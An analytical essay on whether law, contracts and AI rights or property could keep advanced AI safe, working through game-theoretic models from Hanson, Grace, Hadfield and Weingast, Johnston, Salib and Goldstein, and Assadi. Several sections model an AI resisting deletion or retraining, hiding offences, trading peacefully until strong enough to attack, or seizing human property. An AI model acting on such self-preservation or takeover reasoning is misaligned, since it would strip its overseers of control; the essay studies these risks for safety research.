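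Katja Grace, an AI researcher, replied that Hanson had missed the experts' hope for an AI that wants *people* to do well. Such an AI would be far better for people than one that merely trades with them, though Hanson is right that it makes little difference whether a neighbour prefers croquet or chess. Grace compares the benefits of trading with the world economy to the benefits of a world economy that wanted above all to please you.

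Grace still thinks law will get more attention than values, and should, because outsiders can check it. Her argument starts from how hard it is to predict anyone much cleverer than you. Someone who plays chess against a grandmaster can predict who will win but not the moves. This unpredictability is dangerous when the cleverer party has been told only part of what you care about. Grace imagines an AI whose only task is to solve a famous open problem in mathematics. It might conclude that the easiest way is to build weapons and seize more computers. Since nobody expected it to consider this, nobody has told it that people also want to stay alive. She doesn't think this story is likely, but expects milder versions of the problem with weaker AI.

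One remedy is to give the AI all human values, and another is to restrict what it may do. The same unpredictability makes values hard to verify, because if you can't work out what a benevolent superhuman AI would do, you can't tell from its behaviour whether it is benevolent. Grace gives the example of a utilitarian, someone who tries to do the most good overall. If he pushes you in front of a train, he may have done it for the greater good or because he dislikes you, and you would have to redo all his calculations to find out. It is much easier to check whether he broke a rule against pushing people in front of trains.

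She also objects to people saying "we" when they discuss building a safe AI, because almost everyone will have to trust an AI that somebody else built. She compares this with government, where "we should redistribute wealth" can sound fine to someone who would hesitate to give money to an organisation he barely knows on a vague promise that it will do good.

Grace thinks people already live with organisations that are more intelligent than any individual. People ask a company for cheap red paint, later discover that its clever way of making the paint has polluted the water, and then pass a law about the water. She says it is hard enough to find out whether a company gives its staff proper toilet breaks, and virtually impossible to find out whether its policy on breaks is the best one by some agreed set of values. People may leave a partner who fulfils every romantic duty but doesn't seem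 to love them, but few stop buying a product because the manufacturer has the wrong attitude.

Her argument is persuasive for rules like the one on toilet breaks. It is weaker for the many laws that require "reasonable care" or forbid "unfair" terms, since deciding whether someone has broken them takes much the same judgement as assessing values. Inspectors of a company can also get accounts and documents from its employees, whereas an AI may be the only source of information about its own conduct. An AI may also have kept a rule so far only because somebody was watching.

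Grace agrees that if the first powerful AI were so far ahead that it controlled everything almost at once, its values would probably be the thing to focus on. She thinks rules matter more if AI improves quickly but in steps, and if for a long time no single agent becomes more powerful than all of human society.

### How a public rulebook helps people punish together

Neither Hanson nor Grace explains in detail how a common law gets people with different aims to act together. In *What is Law?* (2012), Hadfield, a law professor, and Weingast, a political scientist, model one way this could happen without police. In their model, ordinary people, each acting separately, could deter wrongdoing if some institution told them publicly what counts as wrong.

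Suppose a seller supplies two buyers, Ann and Bob, at $100 each per period. Doing the job properly costs him $40 per buyer. Occasionally he can cut corners with one of them, which saves him the $40 and leaves that buyer with worthless goods. He values a dollar in the next period at 50 cents now.

If he cheats Ann and she alone refuses to buy in the next period, he loses a $60 profit, worth $30 today. He has gained $40 and lost $30, so cheating pays. If Bob refuses to buy as well, the seller loses $60 in today's money and would have done better to be honest. In a 2011 version, Hadfield and Weingast give the general condition for needing both buyers:

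δP/(1 + δ) < c < 2δP/(1 + 2δ)

P is the price, c is the cost of doing the job properly, and δ is the value today of a dollar next period. If the price is $100 and δ is one half, both buyers have to take part whenever the cost is between about $33 and $50.

But Ann and Bob don't agree on what cheating is. Ann's factory keeps almost no stock, so a late delivery stops production. Bob has a large warehouse and hardly notices a delay, but poor packaging ruins his goods. When Ann complains about lateness, Bob can't tell whether the seller has wronged her or she is being fussy. The seller may not have known whether lateness counted as cheating either, and a threat he can't predict won't deter him.

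A public classification of wrongs solves this part of the problem. Suppose a merchants' guild announces that any delivery more than four days late is a breach, sets a standard for packaging, and rules on doubtful cases. Ann would have preferred a stricter deadline and Bob might not have set one, but all three now know which acts will lead to a boycott. The guild needs no power to punish anyone. Hadfield and Weingast suggest that village elders, rabbinical teachings or a supreme court could also supply the classification.

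Besides knowing the rule, Bob needs a reason to enforce it. Suppose the goods are worth $150 to each buyer, and an undeterred seller would cheat each of them in 20% of periods. Buying from him is still worth $20 a period on average (80% of $150, minus $100), so Bob gives up that $20 if he joins a boycott over a wrong done to Ann. In the model, he joins because staying out would show everyone that he no longer finds the rulebook worth enforcing. Ann would then stop boycotting on his behalf, and the seller would be free to cheat them both.

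Bob's decision depends on how well the rulebook matches his complaints. If it prevented every breach he cares about, it would save him an average of $30 a period. If he discounts the future as steeply as the seller does, all those future savings are worth $30 to him today. Boycotting therefore pays if the rulebook covers more than two-thirds of his complaints, provided he can count on Ann. If he valued next period's dollar at 90 cents, the rulebook would need to cover only about 7% of them, so patient people can support a law they often disagree with.

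This is good support for Hanson, because Ann and Bob don't share values and don't care about each other or about fairness. It also suggests why workable laws tend to be public and stable. Bob has to predict how the guild will rule on problems that haven't come up yet, so rules that changed unpredictably would be of little use to him. He would ignore a rulebook that protected only Ann, because it would do nothing for him.

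The model shows that such an arrangement can sustain itself, but not how one gets started. It also assumes that everyone can see what the seller did, which may be unrealistic for an AI working faster than people can follow. Most importantly, it assumes that the seller wants to go on trading. In the example, the most Ann and Bob can take from him is worth $60, so they couldn't deter a breach that earned him $61. An AI that expected to gain a great deal from one theft, or that no longer needed human customers, would be in the same position.

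### Johnston's case for AI safety via law

Johnston (2023) makes the most ambitious version of the argument in *A Case for AI Safety via Law*, claiming that effective legal systems are the best way to address AI safety. He wants improving the law to take priority over further AI development and other alignment work. Both people and AIs would have to know the law and try to obey it, and would face effective intervention when they broke it.

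"Law" here includes statutes, contracts, professional codes, the rules of chess and the rules of a homeowners' association. Johnston would start from existing law and add three rules from the AI researcher Oren Etzioni. An AI would be subject to every law that applies to its human operator, would have to disclose that it isn't human, and could keep or reveal confidential information only with the approval of the information's source. Later laws might forbid AIs to break out of containment or to copy themselves beyond narrow limits. Each body of law would state core values that override its detailed rules, which should make loopholes harder to exploit.

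Johnston's first reason for preferring law is its long record of keeping order. He considers the evidence for it more compelling than the preliminary results behind other approaches to alignment, and he cites the World Justice Project's claim that the rule of law is correlated with higher growth and greater peace. But the correlation may exist because peaceful, prosperous countries find it easier to run good courts. All of the evidence also comes from humans governing other humans, so it is weak evidence of how an AI would respond.

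He also values law because people can read it. Anyone can look up a statute, but rules that an AI has learned from examples are hard to read from its weights. Readable rules help people decide what an AI ought to do, but they don't show whether the AI intends to follow them.

Johnston also argues that democratic law reflects a consensus about ethics, and claims that a minority of people and AIs, however powerful, can't game the law for selfish ends. The second claim contradicts the rest of his paper, where he concedes that critics are right to call legal systems corrupt and open to gaming. He also proposes limits on how much wealth and power any person, company or AI may acquire, and those limits would be unnecessary if powerful minorities couldn't game the law.

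The remaining advantages he lists are that law can adapt as values and technology change, and that legal procedure keeps it from changing too fast. Both are desirable, but they conflict, and he doesn't explain how to set the right speed. His suggestion of a cooling-off period for certain transactions is useful, because it would give people time to examine a deal that an AI could otherwise complete in a fraction of a second.

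The paper responds to the paperclip story by arguing that a runaway AI would break many laws on the way to disaster. It might violate rules on financial transactions, competition, pollution and personal injury, and each offence would give the authorities a chance to step in long before anyone died. This is plausible for a clumsy AI that grows slowly, but a more careful one could obey every law, or hide its offences, until it was strong enough to ignore the police.

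### Who makes the AI law-abiding

When he posted a summary of his paper online, several readers made the same objection. One pointed out that many people already work on regulation, while making an AI want to obey the law is an unsolved technical problem, so the proposal depends on a solution from some other approach to alignment. Another said bluntly that if you can simply tell an AI to follow the law and trust it to do so, it is already safe enough.

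Johnston had set this problem aside in a footnote, saying that methods for building law-abiding AIs were beyond the paper's scope. He told his critics much the same thing, and suggested that techniques from self-driving cars would probably be enough. One critic replied that engineers can model an aeroplane moving along a runway well enough to verify that its software follows a formal set of rules. A busy road is too complicated to model that well, so checking an AI's driving there means trusting another AI's picture of the road.

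The critics also asked how obeying the law differs from having good values. He answered that the two are essentially the same, since democratic law is codified ethics. I think this was a mistake.

With this answer, Hanson's argument loses its best part, that people can agree on a law while disagreeing about ethics. If law and ethics are the same thing, getting an AI to follow the law is as hard as giving it the right values.

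Economists and political scientists face a similar problem with people. In *Microfoundations of the Rule of Law* (2014), Hadfield and Weingast criticise theories that assume people have a taste for obeying the law, because such theories don't explain where that taste comes from. The seller in their own model has no such taste and behaves only because he would lose customers if he cheated.

The objection therefore applies only to some uses of law. People can influence an AI through penalties even if nobody has made it law-abiding, as long as it has something to lose that they can take away. Where penalties won't work, someone has to build respect for law into the AI, and the critics are right that a statute can't do this.

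Even then, law may be a better target for developers than "human values". A reader of Hanson's original argument asked why anyone who could build a robot to value obedience wouldn't give it other good values too. They might, but their customers and neighbours would disagree about which values to choose and would find it hard to check the result. Whichever target developers choose, they still have to do the engineering. *Learning societal values from law as part of an AGI*, a related proposal in which people write the laws and AI learns to interpret them, accepts that alignment will take difficult technical work. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (2026) similarly describes law as a support for other alignment research, not a complete solution.

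Johnston also drew criticism for claiming that law would work for every kind of AI, whether it runs on neural networks or anything else, because all intelligent systems must comply. A law can apply to every design, but a method for making AIs law-abiding might work on only some of them. His critic pointed out that the law would then effectively ban the rest. The critic did not object to such a ban, and noted that a government could require self-driving cars to meet the runway standard of proof, which would keep them off the road until somebody made a breakthrough.

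The paper says that avoiding catastrophe from smarter-than-human AI may require the strongest version of "instrumental convergence" to be false. Instrumental convergence is the idea that sufficiently advanced AIs will tend to seek resources and resist being changed, because doing so helps with almost any goal. He later told a critic that he should probably have left this caveat out, but it was one of the more careful passages in the paper, since an AI with a strong drive to resist correction would also resist a court.

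### When one party is too strong to punish

A further objection is that law protects people badly when power is concentrated. One of Hanson's readers argued that fair markets of the kind he describes have existed only where something stopped the elite from cheating. The same reader thought law might restrain many competing AIs, but not a single AI that held all the power.

The boycott model supports this worry. Suppose a third buyer, Carol, joins Ann and Bob, but a boycott by Ann and Bob alone is still enough to deter the seller. The rulebook then has to satisfy only those two. It can allow the seller to cheat Carol, and the arrangement will be just as stable, because nobody needs her help to enforce it. If Ann and Bob were members of an elite and Carol a peasant, the result would still be a legal order, with public rules that the elite could rely on.

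People could end up in Carol's place. Hanson hopes that robots will use the same law for themselves and for humans. But if robots can punish one another without human help, they can keep the peace among themselves under a law that gives people nothing. So competition between many AIs would restrain each of them but might not protect humans. To be protected, people would also need to remain useful as enforcers or trading partners, or the AIs would need some other reason to include them.

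Limits on wealth and power, such as those Johnston proposes, might help, but only if governments began enforcing them while courts and police could still overrule an AI. Regulators would also need to count copies acting together as one party. Otherwise an AI could stay under the limit by dividing its wealth among a thousand copies of itself.

The case for common laws is strongest where AI agents work for many different owners and none can overpower the rest. A hospital's agent and a drug supplier's agent can do business without sharing aims, but they need to know what counts as a breach of contract and what the consequences are. Grace's point about checking also applies, since the hospital can inspect a delivery more easily than the supplier's motives. Developers of a single AI that could defeat the institutions meant to restrain it can still use the law to decide what to aim for, but they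 would have to make the AI law-abiding before it gained that power.

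## Whether more capable AIs would keep to the law

An AI might keep the law even if nobody has made it law-abiding, because it gains more from trading with people than from robbing them. Similarly, the seller in Hadfield and Weingast's boycott model is honest only while he would lose more by cheating than he would gain. A more capable AI will probably find robbery easier and may find people less useful as trading partners.

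### Why both sides might attack

The prisoner's dilemma is a standard puzzle in game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose. The police hold two suspects in separate cells and offer each the same deal. If both keep quiet, each serves one year in prison. If both confess, each serves five. If only one confesses, he goes free and the other serves ten. Confessing saves a suspect five years if the other confesses and one year if he doesn't, so it is the better choice either way. Both therefore confess and serve five years each, when they could have served one each by keeping quiet.

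Salib and Goldstein (2026), in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, argue that present law puts people and a misaligned AI in a similar trap. Their model has two players, "humans" and "AIs", and each can attack the other or ignore it. An attack is an attempt to disempower the other side for good. For humans, that includes switching the AI off or retraining it to have different goals. These are the payoffs, with the AI's first:

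| | Humans attack | Humans ignore the AI |
|---|---|---|
| **AI attacks** | 1,000 / 1,000 | 5,000 / 0 |
| **AI ignores humans** | 0 / 5,000 | 3,000 / 3,000 |

If humans attack, the AI gets 1,000 by attacking and nothing by ignoring them. If humans ignore it, the AI gets 5,000 by attacking and 3,000 by ignoring them. Attacking is better for the AI in both cases, and the same is true for humans. So both attack and get a combined 2,000, when they would have gotten 6,000 if neither had attacked.

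Only the order of the numbers matters, and Salib and Goldstein derive that order from property law. An AI belongs to the company that made it. If its goals overlap with the company's by 40%, the company gains by replacing it with a model whose goals overlap by 80%. The AI would then achieve none of its goals, so it has reason to resist. If it did, the police and perhaps the army would take the company's side. Half measures are dangerous for both parties, because an AI that killed one executive would face reprisals from everyone else. Threats of punishment add no deterrence, since the AI already expects to be deleted.

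This applies only to what Salib and Goldstein call moderately powerful AIs, which have some chance of defeating humans but can't be sure of it. They class present models as weaker systems, which people can switch off.

The model doesn't establish that conflict is the default. If peace were worth 6,000 to each side instead of 3,000, neither would gain by attacking a peaceful neighbour, and they could coexist without any change in the law. Salib and Goldstein chose the prisoner's dilemma partly because it is the hardest game of this kind to escape. That makes it a good test of a remedy, but it may overstate the need for one.

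### How rights replace one big gamble with many small trades

An obvious remedy is to give AIs a right not to be deleted. The company could still make the AI work for it around the clock, but the AI would be somewhat better off. In Salib and Goldstein's example, an obedient AI now gets 1,500 and humans get 3,500. The AI obeys because rebelling against humans who exploit it would get it only 1,000.

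A small change in the numbers breaks this arrangement. Suppose a successful surprise attack is worth 3,999 instead of 5,000. Humans would have to give up more than 1,000 of that to make obedience worthwhile for the AI, leaving them with less than the 3,000 they could get by ignoring the AI. The promise is also hard to believe, since every concession to the AI leaves humans with less and they would be tempted to take it back.

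Trade is different because both sides gain. Without enforceable contracts, a sale is a prisoner's dilemma, because the buyer would like to take the goods without paying and the seller would like to take the money without delivering. A court removes the temptation by making whoever cheats pay damages. It could enforce a deal in which an AI designs a vaccine in return for computing time, but it couldn't enforce an agreement not to destroy humanity, because a breach would leave nobody to bring the case.

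Salib and Goldstein propose giving AIs the right to make contracts, own property and sue for damage. If an AI couldn't own property, its owner could confiscate whatever it earned, and if it couldn't sue, people could threaten to damage it unless it accepted their terms. Companies already have all three rights. Salib and Goldstein would not give AIs a right to copy themselves freely, improve themselves or keep their activities private.

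In the model, each trade is worth 3 to each side, and both can go on trading indefinitely. A successful surprise attack earns the attacker 5,000 once and ends all trade. After 1,667 trades, an AI that keeps trading has earned more than one that attacked. It also has earnings and future trade to lose, so fines and trading bans can deter it from lesser offences.

Salib and Goldstein ignore discounting, the practice of valuing later gains less than present ones. They say that including it would generally just mean more trades were needed, but this is too optimistic, because with steep enough discounting no number of trades is enough. If the AI values each period's gains at a fraction d of the previous period's, an endless series of trades worth 3 each is worth 3/(1 − d) today, which exceeds 5,000 only if d is above 0.9994. With one trade a day, the AI would have to value a gain a year away at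 no less than about 80% of the same gain today. Thousands of trades a day would make this condition easy to meet, so the argument holds only if trade is frequent or valuable as well as long-lasting.

Studies of people offer some evidence that trade encourages peace. Salib and Goldstein cite an experiment in which Israelis who had the chance to trade Israeli and Palestinian shares became more likely to vote for peace. They also cite a 1999 review that found about twice as many studies linking trade with peace as finding the opposite. But the people in these studies couldn't replace their trading partners with copies of themselves, as an AI might.

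### When an attack pays

The payoff table takes the result of an attack as fixed, but a real attack might fail. Suppose trade is worth 3 a period to an AI, with a discount factor of 0.9. The factor could reflect impatience, or a 10% chance each period that trade will end for some other reason. The value of continued peace is then:

3 + 2.7 + 2.43 + … = 3/(1 − 0.9) = 30

If victory is worth 50 and defeat is worth nothing, an attack with probability p of success is worth 50p on average. Attacking is better than continued trade, which is worth 30, only when p exceeds 60%. In general, the threshold is the value of continued trade divided by the value of victory.

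Growing capability can weaken the peace in two ways. It raises the AI's chance of winning, and it may also make victory more valuable, because a more capable AI could win with less destruction and make better use of what it took. If victory were worth 75, the threshold would fall from 60% to 40%. The threshold also falls if the AI gains less from human labour:

| AI's gain from trade per period | Value of continued trade | Threshold if victory is worth 50 | Threshold if victory is worth 75 |
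|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 40 | 80% | 53% |
| 3 | 30 | 60% | 40% |
| 2 | 20 | 40% | 27% |
| 1 | 10 | 20% | 13% |
| 0 | 0 | Any chance | Any chance |

An AI with a 30% chance of winning a conflict would keep the peace if it gained 3 per period from trade. If its gains from trade fell to 1 per period, it would attack, even though it had become no stronger.

People could raise the threshold back up by making victory less valuable to the AI. Salib and Goldstein suggest a system that would cripple the world's production of advanced chips if an AI took over, since this would hurt the AI more than it would hurt people. If the system cut the value of victory from 50 to 35, the threshold would rise from 60% to 86%. An off switch that worked only some of the time would also help, by lowering the AI's chance of success. Either device might activate by accident.

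A long peace is weak evidence that an AI will stay peaceful if it expects to grow stronger. Suppose its chance of winning is 50% now and will be 90% in five periods. Attacking now is worth 25 to the AI, and trading forever is worth 30. Trading for five periods and then attacking is worth about 39, so the AI would trade peacefully for five periods and then attack. People who foresaw this would have a reason to strike first. Salib and Goldstein acknowledge that their peaceful outcome depends on trade having no fixed last round.

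Trust matters even when peace is the best outcome for both sides, because neither wants to be the only one that doesn't attack. If continued trade is worth 5,100 in the original table, a 10% chance that humans will attack is enough to make the AI prefer attacking first. If trade is worth 10,000, that chance would have to exceed 83%. Salib and Goldstein would therefore grant AIs rights before they become dangerous. People would give up some profit by doing so, which should make their peaceful intentions easier to believe.

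Salib and Goldstein give their own conditions under which the proposal fails. Rights won't restrain an AI that could defeat humanity at almost no cost, or one that has nothing to gain from human work. They could even increase the danger if three things happened together:

- The AI is moderately powerful when it receives its rights.
- It uses its rights to become more powerful.
- It gains so much power that it no longer fears people or benefits from trading with them.

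In that case, the rights would have delayed a war until people were sure to lose it, when they might have won it earlier. To prevent this, Salib and Goldstein would attach duties to the rights. An AI couldn't buy weapons or political influence, or improve itself without human oversight, and it might have to log how it used its computing power. Penalties would depend on how much closer a breach brought the AI to escaping control, since a breach might do no immediate harm.

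They still conclude that rights would probably reduce the overall risk, because a moderately powerful AI without rights is almost certain to attack. This conclusion relies heavily on the original payoff table. If the AI would have stayed peaceful anyway, giving it money and computers only adds danger.

### Whether people would have anything to sell

All this depends on human labour staying valuable to AIs that may be better than people at every job. Salib and Goldstein appeal to comparative advantage, the principle that you can gain by hiring someone less skilled than you if your own time has a better use. In their example, Alice is a tax lawyer who earns $1,000 an hour. She could do her tax return in half an hour, while Betty, an accountant, would take an hour and charge $300. Alice hires Betty because doing the return herself would cost her $500 in lost fees.

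Unlike Alice, an AI can copy itself, so it is more likely to run short of chips or energy than time. The outcome for people depends on which of the two is scarce. If chips are scarce, an AI that wants to find as many prime numbers as possible might pay people to maintain its servers so that it can use every chip for the search. People don't need advanced chips to live, so employing them uses little of what the AI values most.

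People do need energy. Suppose a robot can repair a server with 2 kilowatt-hours of electricity, while feeding, housing and transporting a human to do the job takes 20. An AI that was short of energy would use the robot. It would also want the electricity and farmland that keep people alive. Salib and Goldstein accept that their model does not hold in this case. They hope that a very capable AI would solve the energy shortage, perhaps by building fusion reactors, and that chips would then be the scarce resource.

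Critics think people will be too slow to be worth hiring. *Won't AIs need the rule of law?*, in the online supplement to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, compares people, as fast-thinking AIs would see them, to statues. Salib and Goldstein reply that the more an AI can achieve with each chip, the more it loses by using chips on lesser work, so its gains from hiring people could grow with its abilities. This is correct as economics if people can do the work and the AI can't build a simple machine that does it with few chips.

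However, comparative advantage only shows that trade is better than doing everything yourself, not that it is better than theft. Alice can't kill Betty and take her house, so she can only choose whether to hire her. An AI deciding whether to attack would compare the gains from human labour with the value of everything people own. If server maintenance added 0.5 a period to its gains, peace would be worth 5. If victory were worth 50, the AI would attack once its chance of success passed 10%.

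### Property as a focal point

Assadi is chief of staff at Mechanize, a company that sells training environments to AI developers. In *The case for AI property rights*, he tries to make an argument that doesn't rely on human labour. He thinks people could live off their property, much like Hanson's retired emigrant, and that AIs would leave that property alone to protect their own.

Assadi's main example is Alaska, where the property not owned by the federal government is worth about $1 trillion. The other 49 states could change the constitution to strip Alaskans of their rights, and they would easily win a civil war. Assadi thinks they hold back mainly because everyone else would wonder who was next. People who expect to lose their property stop working and investing, so even those who kept theirs would find less to buy. He also cites revolutions and colonial conquests as evidence.

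Secure property is a focal point, an arrangement that people settle on because each expects the others to. If AIs own property under the same law as people, an AI that helps to rob people weakens the system that protects its own savings. That gives it a reason to respect people's property even if it doesn't like them or want anything from them. An AI that cared only about paperclips could work, invest and spend its money on paperclips.

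In the podcast interview *Guive Assadi on AI Property Rights*, AXRP host Daniel Filan questioned whether the Alaskan example carries over to AIs. Alaskans would fight back, and people in other states can easily imagine themselves in the same position. Useless humans don't seem able to fight back against brilliant AIs, and those AIs don't seem likely to imagine themselves in the humans' position. Assadi replied that AIs will differ in ability too. Suppose humans are the least capable group, followed in ascending order by three types of AI, A, B and C. Type A may be useful today, but better models will eventually replace it, leaving it with savings but no work, just like the humans. It therefore has reason to oppose a rule that lets the strong rob the useless.

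A rough calculation shows when this fear would be strong enough. Suppose people own 5% of all wealth, and the AIs could seize it at no cost and divide it in proportion to what each already has. Suppose also that each AI's risk of later losing everything starts close to zero. An AI with 95 units of wealth would have 100 after the seizure, so it would lose on average by joining in if doing so raised that risk by more than 5 percentage points. If people own 60%, an AI with 40 units would also end up with 100, and the added risk would have to exceed 60 points. In general, the added risk has to exceed the human share of wealth.

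Assadi's argument is strongest once people own little, and he expects AIs to end up with most of the world's property. It is much weaker early on, when people own nearly everything. Salib and Goldstein's argument is stronger at that stage, because AIs still need human workers. The dangerous time would be in between, if human labour lost its value while people still owned a large share of the world's property.

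One of Assadi's two important assumptions is that AI progress will be gradual. If a single AI surpassed the rest of civilisation within days, it could take everything without worrying about what anyone else concluded. Some researchers expect this to happen through a feedback loop in which AI improves its own software. In the model Assadi uses, the outcome depends on r, the number of times software efficiency doubles for each doubling of total research effort. Progress explodes if r is above 1 and fizzles out if it is below 1.

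Assadi thinks there is perhaps an even chance that r has been above 1 in recent history. But past researchers also had growing supplies of chips and data, and those supplies would grow too slowly to keep up with a sudden explosion, so he puts the chance of an explosion at only 5 to 10%. He also points out that AIs have uneven abilities. Models that solve olympiad mathematics problems struggle to book a flight. He last edited the essay in January 2026, so his estimate doesn't account for later progress.

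His other assumption is that AIs won't coordinate perfectly. Even fully rational parties can fail to reach a deal because each hides its strength or can't commit to keeping a promise. AIs with no such problems would not need property rights, and nothing would stop them from acting together against people.

Assadi also expects property rights for AIs to make companies work harder on alignment. If AIs could keep their wages, a company would recover its training costs only by building AIs that chose to pay it back. Filan objected that a company able to do this could presumably align its AIs in other ways too, so nobody would need the property rights. Assadi answered that early AIs may be easy to align but their successors' values could drift, and people would then need a legal system that still protected them. If alignment turned out to be hard from the start, companies would have little reason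 to build such AIs.

### Whether AIs could leave people out

The online supplement's main objection is that AIs could respect one another's property and still take ours. A man who takes eggs from his hens doesn't get a reputation as a thief, and nobody refuses to do business with him. Similarly, an AI could rob people without alarming other AIs. In the previous section's boycott model, the rulebook could likewise leave Carol unprotected as long as nobody needed her help to enforce it.

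Assadi replied that less capable AIs couldn't be sure the robbery would stop with humans, and that they might make trouble for the more capable ones. In an example from AXRP, the most capable AIs do 60% of all work, lesser AIs do 40% and people do none. If the leading AIs robbed people, the lesser AIs might refuse to work for the same wages. Filan suggested that the leading AIs could kill the lesser ones and run copies of themselves on the captured computers. Assadi answered that the lesser AIs might destroy the computers first, and that simple, repetitive jobs may always suit small, cheap models.

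Unlike people, the hen can't negotiate or understand ownership, which weakens the analogy. Assadi thinks such barriers explain why humans don't trade with animals, and that they wouldn't stop AIs from dealing with us. Filan countered that animals do seem to grasp the idea of not being killed, yet people kill them anyway. Assadi replied that animals don't refrain from killing others. He added that most people have never wondered whether AIs will treat them the way people treat pigs, whereas AIs will know that more capable successors are coming.

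Filan pointed out that people who work on AI risk have thought about more capable successors for years, and his impression is that most of them still eat meat. Assadi replied that perhaps he should go back to being a vegetarian. Filan's evidence is anecdotal, but it is the closest either of them came to testing Assadi's reasoning, and it counts against that reasoning.

*Won't AIs need the rule of law?* suggests that AIs might also be able to check one another's intentions by inspecting each other's minds, redesigning themselves so that others can see they are trustworthy, or jointly building a new AI to represent them all. People couldn't take part, because they couldn't tell an honest design from a deceptive one. Assadi doubts that this would work well, because neural networks are opaque even to themselves and one party could hide a back door in a jointly built AI. He adds that the law can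 protect weaker parties without perfect equality, since Amazon is vastly better organised than a man selling ice cream on a beach, and the man's property is safe.

But the seller is safe partly because Amazon's managers and the police belong to the same species as he does. AIs could also exclude people from the law's protection without being able to inspect one another perfectly. Suppose people own 5% of all wealth. If robbing them would raise an AI's own risk of being robbed by 20 percentage points, the AI would leave them alone. If AIs could inspect one another well enough to cut that added risk to 2 points, it would gain by taking part in the robbery.

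If a single AI dominated the world, or several merged into one, the reasoning about focal points would no longer apply. The supplement treats this as a real possibility but not a certainty. Assadi agrees that property rights would give little protection in that case, and this scenario accounts for much of the risk he still sees. On the podcast, he estimated off the cuff that the chance of an outcome such as human extinction or slavery is 5 to 10% if AIs have property rights, and perhaps twice that if they don't.

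Another thought experiment in the supplement is a city whose laws give mice most of the property and all the big decisions. The mice choose by running over one of the options on a board, and the human residents have to obey. It is easy to predict that the humans would soon hold nearly all the power, even though nobody could say exactly when the arrangement would end or what would replace it. By the same reasoning, AIs would not keep obeying laws that left much slower and weaker beings in charge.

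Assadi needs less than this, because people in the future he describes would own property without having to run anything. There are precedents for owning property without political power. Salib and Goldstein note that foreign residents and companies often can't vote, yet few governments tax them so heavily that their rights become worthless. They explain that such taxes would destroy the gains from trade. But that wouldn't protect people who have nothing left to trade except what they own.

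The mice could lose their city without a general uprising, and Filan raised a similar worry about people. If each of 200 AIs independently had a 0.5% chance of ever seizing human property, the chance that at least one would do so is about 63%, and after the first seizure the others would have less reason to hold back. Assadi found this somewhat concerning and suggested that AIs might police one another to protect the system. They would have a reason to do so only while they believed an attack on people threatened them too.

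## Legal interpretation and contract theory as ways to instruct AI

Even an AI that doesn't want anyone's property has to work out what its owner wants, and its instructions will never cover everything. People who draft contracts and statutes have the same problem. They choose words that will govern events years away, and courts must decide what those words require when something unexpected happens.

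Boeglin (2026), in *Aligning Artificial Intelligence to the Law*, gives the example of a user who asks ChatGPT to book a room at the best hotel in Speedway, Indiana, on 30 May 2027. The Indianapolis 500 motor race is on that day, so the highest-rated hotel with a vacancy charges $1,000, while an equally good hotel in neighbouring Indianapolis costs far less. The right choice depends partly on whether the user is going to the race, which the instruction doesn't mention. ChatGPT could ask, and OpenAI has said its agent requests permission before important actions. But users can't always reply in time, and Boeglin doubts that an assistant will be much use in the long run if it has to check every decision.

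### Four ways to complete an instruction

Suppose a clinic tells its AI purchasing agent, "Every month, buy 100 boxes of surgical gloves from the cheapest supplier." The instruction works until a seller halves the number of gloves in each box, a shortage pushes up the price, or a marketplace offers the agent's developer a commission on every sale.

The clinic could add a fixed rule, such as "never pay more than $60 a box". Anyone can check a receipt against this rule, and the clinic knows the most it will spend. But the rule fits only the situations its author had in mind. If the price rises to $61, the agent buys nothing, and the clinic saves $100 but has to cancel operations. If a seller charges $59 for a half-full box, the agent accepts, though each glove now costs nearly twice as much. The clinic can write a new rule after each failure, but that rule won't cover the next situation nobody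 foresaw.

An open standard, such as "buy with reasonable care", handles both cases without anyone having foreseen them. But the clinic can't be sure what the agent will do. Paying $61 in a shortage is clearly reasonable, but $150 might not be. Courts judge care by asking what a reasonable person would have done, which is an odd question about software that can compare 10,000 sellers in a minute. Reasonable care also does little about divided loyalties. If two suppliers are equally good and one pays the developer a commission, the agent could choose that one every time without being careless.

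A fiduciary duty deals with the commission. Fiduciaries, such as trustees and company directors, must act in the best interests of the people they serve and not for their own gain. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* applies this to AI assistants, which would stay within their authority, avoid conflicts of interest and ask when an instruction is unclear. But loyalty to the clinic can harm everyone else. In a shortage, a loyal agent might buy a year's supply of gloves and leave the hospital across town with none.

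An agent guided by precedent would look at how the clinic settled similar cases and why. If a manager approved $72 a box last winter because the clinic had operations booked, paying $61 for the same reason is an easy decision, but paying $72 when the operating theatre is closed is not. Precedents make a vague standard more predictable, but they are little help when nothing similar has happened. The agent may also learn the wrong lesson, perhaps that high prices are fine in winter. If thousands of agents consult the same record, a bad decision can spread.

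A sensible clinic would combine these methods, as employers already do with human staff. It might set a firm monthly spending limit, expect reasonable care and loyalty below that limit, and keep a record of past decisions. For buying gloves, this would probably improve little on an ordinary prompt, since a good language model can identify a half-full box as a bad deal. Legal methods are more useful where competent people disagree about what an instruction means.

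### Rules, reasoning and institutions

*Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* describes how AI designers can use law as a source of rules, a method of reasoning and a model for institutions.

The most direct approach is to instruct AI to follow the law. A coding agent building a website would check licences and leave out photographs it had no permission to use, whether or not copyright law applied to the agent itself. Cullen O'Keefe and co-authors proposed this kind of law-following AI in 2025. They would also change the law to give AI agents legal duties of their own, which agents can't have at present because the law doesn't treat them as legal actors. Others would leave the law unchanged and design agents to avoid anything that would be illegal if a person did it. Statutes in California and New York already describe some AI risks similarly, as conduct that would be murder, assault,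 extortion or theft if a human committed it.

Someone still has to decide which country's law applies. The clinic's agent might run on a server in Ireland, work for a user in Texas and buy from a supplier in Malaysia. Courts have rules for such conflicts, but an agent would have to apply them correctly before each purchase, possibly in seconds.

The second approach borrows the reasoning that judges use. Suppose a developer has told an AI system to "respect privacy", and a user asks it to identify the person behind an anonymous social media account from public information. A judge facing a similar question would look at earlier cases and ask what the rule was for. Nicholas Caputo, a legal scholar, has argued for using methods like these, which have the advantage of working on a developer's own principles as well as on statutes. But judges disagree about method. One who keeps to the plain meaning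 of the words might say that public information isn't private, while one who considers the rule's purpose would probably refuse to identify the account's owner. The developer would have to choose between these schools of interpretation, a choice that *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* deliberately leaves open.

The third approach treats legal institutions as models for design. Shareholders, for example, have rights to information and control that keep managers in check, and people might want similar rights over AI agents. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* places part of John Nay's work under this approach, though his proposal that people write the laws and AI learns to interpret them also draws on the other two.

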